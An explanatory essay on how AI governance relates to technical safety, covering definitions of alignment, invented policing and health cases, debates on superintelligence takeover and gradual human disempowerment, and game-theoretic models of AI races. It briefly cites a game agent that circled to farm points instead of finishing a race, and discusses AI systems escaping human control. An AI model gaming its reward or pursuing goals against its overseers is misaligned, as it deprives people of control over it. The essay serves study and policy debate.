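# AI governance and technical safety: how political institutions shape which AI systems get built and who benefits

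## What AI governance and technical safety each ask

AI governance is the laws, policies, norms and organisations that shape how people build and use AI, and the effort to improve them. Technical safety is the research and engineering that aims to make an AI system behave as intended and not cause harm. People in both fields want AI to turn out well, and some work in both. A safety engineer usually starts with a system someone has already decided to build and asks whether it will do what it should. A governance researcher asks who made that decision and on what authority, what else the money could have bought, and who gains from the result.

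Many of those decisions fall to political institutions, meaning bodies or lasting rules that assign authority, such as a legislature, a ministry, a court, a regulator or a law on who controls a company. It takes both argument and evidence to judge how far these institutions determine which AI systems exist, and whether they make those systems safer or more dangerous.

### Governance in two senses

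Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2022), distinguishes a descriptive and a normative sense of the term. In the descriptive sense, AI governance is whatever policies, norms, laws and institutions shape how AI is built and deployed, so even a country with no AI law has some. The normative sense is the aspiration that these arrangements promote good decisions, which Dafoe describes as effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. People who complain that a country "has no AI governance" nearly always mean the normative sense.

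Dafoe adds that governance "consists of much more than acts of governments". He counts norms, rituals and informal rules as institutions, alongside regulators and legislatures. On this view, an insurer that refuses to cover a product takes part in governance, and so do engineers who refuse to work on a weapon. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, an early set of slides, he suggested that AI researchers could help with governance by improving public understanding, building an international network for science diplomacy, and picking technical problems that matter for social ones. None of this requires a government post. Political institutions are therefore only one part of governance, but they are the part that can compel people who disagree.

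The distinction between governance and technical safety comes from an earlier work with the same main title, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda he wrote at Oxford. In it, AI safety covers the technical questions of how to build AI, and governance covers the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. Dafoe adds in a footnote that all the work needed to build beneficial AI can be divided this way, with each task in exactly one of the two categories.

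He explained the governance side by comparing it to building a new city. The work requires knowing the technical constraints, such as the price and strength of steel. It also requires understanding how the rival motives of developers, residents and businesses could lead to outcomes that hurt them all, and working out what a good city would look like. An engineer can calculate how tall a tower can safely be, but not whether the city needs a tower or a hospital.

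### Technical safety and alignment

Many writers use "AI safety" to cover more than engineering. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest use, in which a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. That includes work on bias, privacy and the concentration of private power, as well as proposals for governing AI. Governance research can therefore be part of AI safety on their definition, while Dafoe's makes the two mutually exclusive. Adding "technical" removes most of the confusion because it limits the term to work on the system itself. This is close to the older description that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote from Amodei and colleagues (2016), who wrote of "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design".

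Alignment is the part of technical safety that concerns giving a system the goals its developers or users intend, but the word is now used more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines alignment by reference to human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three separate ideals that go by this name. A system may count as aligned because it reliably does the task its developers set, because its use does not create or worsen undesirable social trends, or because it does not pursue goals of its own that could end in a takeover from humans.

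These ideals can conflict. Reducing a model's tendency to make things up helps it do its task and may slow the spread of misinformation. Researchers who worry about takeover may still object because the change makes the system more competent, unless it comes with other safeguards. The narrow definition, fidelity to what developers or users intend, has the advantage of keeping the question of whose intentions count explicit.

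### Two invented examples

Suppose a city police force orders a camera system to identify people who have marched against the mayor. The contract requires software that matches faces in a crowd against a list of photographs, by day and by night, with no more than one false match in ten thousand. The supplier meets every term, outside testers confirm the error rate, and nobody breaks into the system. The force then loads the marchers' photographs and sends officers to their homes.

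The system works as designed, and making it more accurate would help the police and leave the protesters worse off. The outcome might have been different with a council that could refuse the purchase, a law requiring a warrant, a judge willing to enforce that law, or a supplier whose owners turn down such contracts.

*Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) states that an AI system that does what its operator intends may still not fit public values. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, apply this to future AI with general, human-like abilities. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid raising that risk, but they regard good governance as essential either way.

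The camera case also fits poorly into one of the more careful technical classifications of risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, distinguishes four areas. In misuse, a user causes harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms the system causes without knowing it, and structural risks arise from the interaction of many parties, where no one person could have prevented the harm by acting differently. If the camera supplier knew what the police wanted, the first three do not apply. The fourth fits badly too, since one police chief could have prevented the harm by deciding differently. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive. They also leave structural risks out of the paper's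 scope because these often need new norms or institutions, and they call technical solutions "only half of the picture".

Suppose a public health service is well governed. Parliament funds it properly, it treats everyone free of charge, it publishes its contracts, and patients sit on the committee that chooses new equipment. The committee picks a model that detects skin cancer from photographs. Although nobody intends or profits from the difference, the model misses one tumour in twenty among patients with light skin and one in five among patients with dark skin, because few of its training photographs showed dark skin.

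Here the remedy is technical. Somebody has to collect the missing photographs, retrain the model, add a warning for images unlike those in the training set, and report error rates for each group. The health service can demand this work and pay for it, and a good service will discover the fault sooner than a bad one, but a vote cannot lower the error rate. A critic might reply that the gap in the photographs has political causes. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) is among the works that reject the split between governance and technical safety altogether. The examples support the more modest claim that a good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the other.

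The answers do affect each other, mainly through the safety tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer. Dafoe set out a range of views on its size. The tax might be 1 to 10 per cent of the system's development cost if modest effort suffices, or 10 to 100 per cent if safety is about as demanding as in nuclear power. It exceeds 100 per cent if safety resembles a moon landing without a single test launch. He also included "we don't know" among the views. If the tax is low and being slightly ahead of a rival brings little reward, institutions much like the present ones may cope. If the tax is high and being ahead brings a large reward, he expected the governance problem to be far harder and perhaps to need extreme solutions.

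Engineering also helps government. Shah and colleagues point out that a method for aligning a model to any chosen target gives regulators something they can require, even where the requirement is vague.

### Five channels, and how a frontier model is made

Institutions can affect an AI system through five channels:

- They pay for research, through grants, public laboratories and tax relief, and so influence which ideas anyone can afford to try.
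- They buy products, and can attach conditions to the purchase; the usual name for this is procurement.
- They make rules that forbid some designs and uses, require others, and settle who pays for damage.
- They control access to chips, data and finished models, for example by export controls, which require permission before foreigners may receive a technology.
- They assign ownership and income, through company law, patents, taxes and public shareholdings.

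How developers make a system determines where each channel acts. The hardest case is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Bengio and colleagues describe development in stages, which overlap in practice.

To build a model, developers and hired data workers first gather vast numbers of examples from across the internet, then clean, label and filter them. Filtering is a safety measure because it can remove dangerous knowledge before the model learns it. Copyright and privacy rules apply at this stage, as do labour rules, because people do much of the labelling, often under cross-border contracts. Current models perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, so a government could pay for a collection of texts in such a language when no company finds it worthwhile.

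Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. The first and largest phase of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A government that controls the supply of chips therefore has some control over who can attempt it, and a government that builds a public computing centre can let more developers try. Distillation weakens this control. Developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation alone cannot surpass the best existing models, but it helps other developers catch up cheaply.

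Training begins with pre-training, which exposes the model to data and produces a base model with broad information but no particular job. Post-training then refines the model, largely by rewarding outputs that human raters or automatic checks approve and penalising the rest. Much alignment work happens at this stage, because developers put their intentions into the model by choosing what to reward. A large customer can influence that choice through contract terms, and public research funds can pay for better methods.

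Developers alternate testing with post-training until the model meets their specification. Legislators can require particular tests or publication of the results, and an agency may negotiate access to a model before its public release. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Most of this risk management remained voluntary, though a few legal regimes were beginning to make parts of it compulsory.

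Before release, developers combine the model with filters, tools and an interface. They may sell access while keeping the model on computers they control, or publish its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the learned numbers that largely determine the model's output, and nobody can recall them once they are published. Procurement, rules on use and controls on access apply at this stage. They have less effect on a model that a company keeps for its own staff, because outsiders know little about such systems.

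Ownership and income matter at more than one stage. Whoever controls the company decides whether the work starts, and the law on profits and taxes determines where the money goes after customers pay.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Dafoe listed several methods for studying AI politics: mathematical and informal theory, historical and contemporary case studies, close contact with the people involved, statistics, and scenario planning. These methods establish different things, and knowing what each can establish helps readers avoid being misled.

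A formal model is a set of assumptions in mathematical form, with the conclusions that follow from them. For example, if two firms would each gain more from arriving first than they would lose by skipping a safety test, a model can show that both will skip it, even though both would have preferred that neither did. This result is a proof, so no data can refute it, but it doesn't establish whether any real firms are in this position. Models are most useful for finding out which assumption an argument depends on.

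Case studies start with a single event and trace its causes. A historian who reads the memos and interviews the officials can sometimes show, step by step, how a particular hearing led a minister to cancel a project. One good case proves that this can happen but gives little idea of how often it does. Historians also tend to choose episodes that ended dramatically.

To measure a typical effect, researchers need to make comparisons. But towns that audit the AI they buy may also be careful in other ways, and that care, rather than the audits, may explain their better record. A quasi-experiment avoids this problem by using an event or rule outside the subjects' control. Suppose a law requires towns with more than 50,000 people to audit. Towns of 49,000 and 51,000 are otherwise similar, so if the larger ones start buying safer systems, the law is the likely cause. The estimate applies to towns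 near the threshold, in that country and in those years. It fails if towns can manipulate their population figures, or if another rule takes effect at the same threshold.

Surveys record people's answers to particular questions. With a random sample, statisticians can calculate how much the result may differ by chance from the answer the whole population would give. The effect of the wording is harder to calculate, and because AI is so new, many respondents may have no settled opinion before they are asked. Researchers can test the effect of wording by varying it at random, which makes the survey an experiment. Even then, a large majority in favor of a rule does not show that a legislature will pass it or that it would work.

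Researchers who put the same questions to several deployed models can document that the answers differ, but they can seldom tell from the answers alone whether a law, a company's policy or the training data caused the difference. A statute or company charter is good evidence of what somebody has to do, but finding out whether they do it requires other evidence.

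## Conceptual arguments: can safety be separated from politics?

An AI system can work and still do harm, as the police cameras did, and a well-governed institution can still buy a faulty model, as the health service did. Writers who accept both points disagree about which problem to tackle first, and about whether anyone can work on technical safety without taking a side on who should hold power. They take four positions, none of which rests mainly on data, so the way to test each is to set out its premises and see which of them a critic would deny.

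### Control before distribution

*Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a blunt statement of the view that control comes first. Its subject is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can at present put any particular goal into an AI.
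2. A superintelligence built under those conditions would kill everyone.
3. It therefore makes no difference, for now, whose goals its builders would have liked to give it.
4. Arguing about whose goals it should have does damage in the meantime, because the argument makes superintelligence look like a prize and encourages countries to race for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should agree on an international ban and leave until later the question of whose goals such a system should pursue. If anyone ever learns how to choose its goals, Yudkowsky and Soares would have it pursue what all living humans would want if they knew more and were more the people they wish they were. They call this coherent extrapolated volition, and they regard debating it today as a distraction.

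Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty as the remedy, so their argument is not a case for funding engineers ahead of political scientists. They want political work on prohibition to start at once and questions of distribution to wait. Their argument also doesn't cover the police cameras, which a supplier can control and which don't threaten human survival, though they may endanger the marchers' lives.

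In an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith challenges the reasoning behind the second step. He grants that asking "aligned with whom?" can divide people and spur a race. But Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile. Two slightly different standards of what is good can agree on all the choices people ordinarily face, but a system that searches a vastly larger range of possibilities for the highest score on one standard will probably choose an outcome that scores badly on the other. The same reasoning applies to people. Two people who both prize happiness but define it a little differently would, with enough power, each want a future that the other found worthless. On that view, it matters enormously which human a superintelligence obeys. If human differences turn out to be harmless, small errors in an AI's goals may also be less deadly. Carlsmith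 thinks that a great many people would do much better than a misaligned machine.

This makes the question of distribution more important, but it doesn't show that the question can't wait. It can wait if the choice will still be open later, as it would be under a ban that holds. Without a ban, companies will keep building, and somebody will already own a superintelligence by the time anyone learns to control one. People who accept "control first, distribution later" but reject the ban therefore need another reason to think distribution can wait.

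### Aligned with whom?

An AI system can do what its operator wants and still harm other people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, which means that a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups or society, including externalities (costs that fall on people outside the transaction). A haulage firm's route planner that sends lorries past a school to save four minutes is directly aligned with the firm, and better engineering will make it find such routes more reliably. The firm's goals conflict with the neighbourhood's, and Korinek and Balwit argue that such conflicts need governance to mediate them, both by enforcing existing norms on developers and operators and by designing new norms that apply to the AI systems themselves. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value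 Alignment*, observe that most technical discussion is framed around one person with one AI agent, where this conflict cannot arise.

Even when an AI system serves only one person, the goal of alignment is ambiguous. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. The first two differed in a boat-racing game that he cites, where an agent trained to maximise its score circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. The others conflict in ordinary life. For example, a smoker might tell an AI assistant that does his shopping to order cigarettes, and his past purchases show the same preference, but his interest in staying healthy is a reason to refuse.

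Gabriel argues from three premises that choosing an AI system's goal is a separate problem from making the system pursue it. First, a method for making a system pursue a goal does not determine which goal to give it. Second, people disagree deeply about which goals are right. Third, facts about what people do or believe cannot settle what they ought to do, because people may be mistaken. Somebody therefore has to choose on behalf of people who disagree, and Gabriel thinks the task is to find fair principles that they could all endorse on reflection, whichever moral theory is true.

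Some engineers hope to avoid choosing a system's values by having it learn them from examples. In inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, a program observes behaviour and infers what goal would explain it. Gabriel replies that someone still has to decide whom the system learns from. This could mean choosing a moral expert for it to imitate, or deciding whether to include sociopaths and fanatics when it learns from the behaviour of millions.

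Gabriel also doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem now and add whatever values people like later. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward. This suits moral theories that tell people to maximise something, such as utilitarianism, better than theories built on rights, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. It also fits poorly with the idea that people need only enough of certain goods. The method may therefore narrow the choice of values before anyone has debated them. This worry is partly out of date, because Gabriel wrote before chatbots could discuss moral reasons fluently. Developers can now write principles in plain language and train a model to follow them, and some have let members of the public help draft the principles. But the concern that technical choices may limit which values can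 be added afterwards does not depend on one training method, and it counts directly against postponing the debate about values.

A defender of purely technical work can answer that people don't need to agree about the good life to avoid disaster. Gabriel himself describes a "minimalist" conception of alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes. Nearly every such scheme rules out killing everyone, so engineers who aim only to prevent that don't need to wait for philosophers or parliaments. This argument seems right for catastrophes that almost everybody would recognise as such, but it doesn't cover the lorries, the cameras or most of what governments argue about.

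### Harm without malfunction or misuse

In a hypothetical case, ten newspapers each buy a program to write headlines that bring in readers. Every program does what its editor asked, and no editor wants to mislead anyone. The headlines still grow shriller, because an editor who holds back loses readers to the other nine. An inspector would find no faulty program or guilty user.

Dafoe's slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, place structural risk alongside accidents and misuse, an idea he credits to joint work with Remco Zwetsloot. He lists eight sources of structural risk: diffuse harms and benefits, high uncertainty, a fast-moving problem, irreversible achievements, unclear responsibility, widely available technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, technical difficulty, and competitive incentives. At least three of these apply to the newspapers. Competition among AI developers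 is another case, which game theorists have modelled.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, cultures and states serve human interests to the extent that they do. One reason is that people deliberately control them, as when they vote, strike or boycott. The other is that these systems need people. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US national output for over a century, and workers spend their pay as customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep institutions serving the people they govern, and that its importance is hard to see because nobody has ever lived without it.

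If AI does people's work better or more cheaply, firms and states depend less on people. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a cautious state falls behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. They also expect problems in one system to spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying. A government that supports people who lost their wages gains economic power over them, so everyone becomes more reliant on the state just as it needs them less. People could eventually lose all influence over their future, and perhaps the means of survival, "while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

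In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, Tom Davidson accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people would still have income. Capital has human owners, whose AI systems could invest for them, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned. People with money would still decide which culture to pay for. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power while truthful AI advisers were warning them. He guesses that a future in which engineers solve alignment but every human still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

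Owning something is not quite the same as controlling it. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. This example gives Kulveit and colleagues only limited support, because English kings lost much of that power through civil war and deposition rather than gradually. A better answer to Davidson is that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, and that willingness is part of what is in doubt.

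Davidson accepts that competition could take influence away from most people while a small group of owners and officials kept theirs, even if no one in the group set out to seize power. But he rejects the claim that everybody would lose influence. Most people would fare about the same in either case, and making each system more obedient to its operator would prevent neither outcome.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* disputes a different premise, the link between paying taxes and having a voice in government. It also argues that stopping firms and countries from using better AI would take far more coordination than preventing anyone from developing it. If so, the structural argument leads towards a ban on development, which Yudkowsky and Soares want for other reasons.

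Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the whole scenario as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. He objects that feedback in the scenario only makes matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for and against advanced AI before it arrives, so the path may branch or reverse. This criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss states that restrain markets and citizens who protest, and give reasons to think both may fail. But those reasons are forecasts about politics, and the technology does not guarantee that they will prove correct.

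### Who gains from a technical agenda

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that technology can be political in itself, not only in how people use it. He described two ways this can happen. A technology's design can settle a dispute in one group's favour, or the technology can require a particular form of authority, as he thought the atom bomb requires a strict chain of command. His best-known example was the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had built them low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black people who depended on buses.

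The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that the law already barred buses from the parkways, and that low bridges were normal on such roads. The same year, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper pointed to a timetable for buses to Jones Beach, which Moses had supposedly closed to them. The historian Thomas Campanella later measured the bridges and found them lower than those on comparable parkways, which partly supports Caro's story but can't prove a motive.

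Winner's thesis does not depend on the bridge example, because he gave other examples in which nobody had to intend harm. One was a tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California, that made economic sense only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though Winner did not think anyone had plotted this.

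A similar argument applies to research agendas. How people define a problem affects who gets funding and whose views are heard. If the problem with AI is that systems may not do what their developers intend, then the experts are the developers themselves, who stand to gain a great deal from what they build, and the remedy is for them to build it more carefully.

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper (2025) argues that leading AI companies admit catastrophe is possible but describe it mostly as an alignment problem, and that solving this problem could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions. In his view, alignment would be sufficient for safety only if no catastrophe came from systemic effects and the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. Nuclear technology is his comparison: it generates electricity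 or destroys cities as its users wish, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. He would rather see the field build government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters.

According to Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describes the AI safety community's culture as concentrating on the technical problem of alignment and driving much of today's research and policymaking. In Britain, for example, the government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and announced that it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger objected that car engineers had once designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and that women died in crashes at much higher rates as a result. They asked which of the new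 experts were trained to answer the question "whose values and intentions?" The history of the seat belt is good evidence that narrow expertise makes worse products, but weaker evidence for Casper's further claim that the narrowness benefits the manufacturers.

Readers of Casper's essay replied that he was attacking a view almost nobody holds. One wrote that alignment researchers talk about governance constantly and that several organisations had moved staff or money into it. The same reader compared alignment research to developing containment equipment for laboratories that study dangerous viruses. Some laboratories use inadequate containment, the reader argued, but inventing good containment was still worthwhile, and some people should improve the equipment while others press laboratories to use it. Casper answered that he was glad to have such equipment and was criticising the frontier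 companies and their allies, who he thinks give alignment more attention than its usefulness warrants.

Another reader argued that systems much smarter than people would solve most coordination problems, making today's institutional troubles obsolete within a few decades. This assumes the systems would work for everyone, which Korinek and Balwit regard as unsettled.

Showing that AI companies benefit from talk of alignment does not show that alignment is easy or unimportant, because a claim can be true even when the people making it profit from it. Concern about losing control also does not always serve the companies. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the most extreme form of that concern, and the ban they propose would end the frontier companies' main project. The companies benefit when the belief that the danger is technical is combined with the belief that building should continue.

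### What counts as AI safety

If a label helps decide whose concerns are heard, people will fight over its definition. Wang compares two American documents. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) covers discrimination and bias under safety and recommends independent audits. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was mainly about models that might cause mass casualties or huge financial losses. A model could meet the standards of either document and fail those of the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning an idea that lets different groups work together without agreeing on its definition. But Wang thinks this looseness also lets chip export controls, which are mostly about competition with China, pass as safety measures.

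Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to settle what "AI safety" means. They define it broadly, in terms of reducing harm, and argue against two narrower definitions. One restricts the field to catastrophes from future systems, and the other to the methods of safety engineering. They argue that both separate things that belong together. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. Restricting the field to engineering would also exclude proposals to license large models, and even theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power. They add that narrow definitions would let developers claim to be committed to safety while resisting effective regulation, which is close to Casper's complaint.

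Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition moves the boundary between safety and politics but does not remove it. It covers the private concentration of power, but they say that questions of power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about reducing harm. They leave much of that work outside safety, along with justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Suppose a mayor had no lawful authority to install the cameras but used them only to find lost children. Someone could object without pointing to any harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also acknowledge that safety researchers usually assume that a given outcome is harmful and that they can measure it. Political arguments are often about whether the outcome is harmful, and to whom.

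### Where the positions conflict

Control can be necessary for a good outcome without being sufficient. A person can consistently believe that an uncontrollable superintelligence would benefit nobody, that a controllable one would still serve some people's goals over others', and that a world of obedient systems could still leave most people powerless. They can also believe that AI companies have an interest in stressing the first of these claims.

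Some of the disagreements are real, though. In the discussion below his essay, Casper wrote that alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody can put a chosen goal into an AI. They and Casper may disagree partly because they have different systems in mind, but the rest is an engineering dispute that political theory won't resolve.

Some want to postpone the question of whose goals a system serves, but Gabriel suspects that developers may already be answering it through their technical choices. This conflict would mostly disappear if developers stopped building these systems, and it gets worse the longer they continue. Davidson also disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about timing. Davidson expects that if people lose influence gradually, they will have time to understand the problem and respond, with AI to help them. Kulveit and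 colleagues fear that by then people will have lost the means to respond.

The last conflict is over resources, and it would remain even if every side's premises were true. As Casper's critics said, research on alignment and research on institutions do not contradict each other, but a foundation with one grant to give or a minister with one advisory board to fill still has to choose between them.

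## Formal models of competition: when institutions make AI safer or more dangerous

In a race to build advanced AI, developers benefit from finishing first and can move faster by spending less on safety. It is hard to tell by verbal argument alone whether a subsidy, standard or treaty would slow such a race, so game theorists have built models of it. In some of these models, under certain conditions, a safety standard makes products less safe and better safety engineering makes a disaster more likely.

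In most of the models, the predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. All the players may dislike this outcome.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model that later researchers have often extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

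score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because they never finish.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the amount the team loses when a rival wins. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

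Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The follower therefore holds back as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or more simply, s ≤ Δ/e.

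The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't make it worthwhile for the follower to overtake. This level is Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

Capability and safety are measured on the same scale because a team's score is its capability minus its safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would make its expected payoff just under 0.2 too. Letting the leader win gives the follower an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so it doesn't try to overtake. If enmity rises to 1.0, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent, even though both teams' engineers are as skilled as before.

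Because the leading team's advantage can vary, Armstrong and colleagues also derived the average risk when each team's capability is random. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster with two teams is 23 per cent at an enmity of 0.5 and 42 per cent at 1.0. With five teams, the risk at an enmity of 0.5 rises to 45 per cent, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

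Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They also found that disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, though researchers using later models dispute that result.

### Sharing the gains

How much a team loses when a rival wins depends partly on what the rival does with its winnings. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies commit in advance to donating much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Their main aim was fairness. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the race model and found that it could also make the race safer.

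In their version the winner donates a share τ of the prize. Companies may not value donations as highly as money they keep, so the model includes a "donation enmity", w. If w is 0.2, a company values a donated pound at 80 per cent of a pound in its own account. The winner and the losers value the donations equally, so it matters less who wins. The clause multiplies the enmity between companies by

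(1 − τ) / (1 − τw).

If w is 0.2 and both companies in the earlier race, with its lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, have pledged half the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader would give away half its winnings, but it is much more likely to have any. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, and the follower's rises from 0.20 to 0.47. A pledge of about 65 per cent would bring complete safety and raise the leader's expected payoff to 0.87.

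The companies can also gain if they sign before anyone knows who is ahead. In the typical race that Bova and colleagues examined, with two companies and an enmity of 0.5, both benefit from pledging the entire prize if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. This limit is higher in more dangerous races because the companies have more to gain from safety. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks being the only donor.

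This result bears on the argument that control should come first and distribution later. In the model, an agreement about distribution makes the first system safer, but only if the agreement is in place before anyone wins, so a promise to settle distribution afterwards would not make the system safer.

The clause's weak point is enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues reply that companies have a strong incentive to find ways to bind themselves, and that even a company that discovers it is ahead would usually prefer having the clause to having none. That is a good reason to expect companies to keep the agreement during the race, but the winner may no longer want to once it has the money. The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize and hand over part of it, which is reasonable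 for profits but much less so for military superiority.

### Risk compensation and cheaper compute

Safety engineers can make a race more dangerous if rivals respond to safer technology by using more of it, a response known as risk compensation. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to minimise its risks. They found that when rivals are not deploying the riskiest technologies, work to make those technologies safer will achieve less than expected, or even backfire, because of risk compensation.

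Suppose an automatic weapons system has a 30 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake, so two hostile states use a less capable system with a 5 per cent chance. Engineers then cut the automatic system's risk to 15 per cent. Each state now decides that the military advantage is worth the risk and switches to the automatic system, which triples the risk of an accidental war. If the states had already been using the automatic system, the same work would have halved the risk. Cutting the automatic system's risk to 2 per cent would make war by mistake less likely in either case.

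Stafford and colleagues also reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead always makes the winner at least as safe. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is behind but reasonably capable may gamble on a system it barely understands if it is desperate not to lose. In that case, the shared risk falls if the state catches up. The state behind waits if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it has little capability.

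Cheaper compute can also raise or lower risk, according to Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. The exponents α and β describe how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, while A and B describe how productive the developer is. θ measures the safety tax, or how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. It may be low or even negative if only safe products sell, as is probably true of self-driving cars.

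When compute gets cheaper, developers buy more of it for both safety and performance. Suppose that each grows with the square root of the compute used for it, so that α and β are both 0.5, and that developers double the compute they use for each. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 29 per cent, because the system becomes harder to control faster than safety work improves. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19 per cent. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper compute lowers safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example.

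A government therefore needs some idea of θ to tell whether a public computing centre will make AI safer, but there is little evidence about its value. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved similarly as the models grew. This is mildly encouraging, but it does not show that control will be as easy to scale in far more capable systems.

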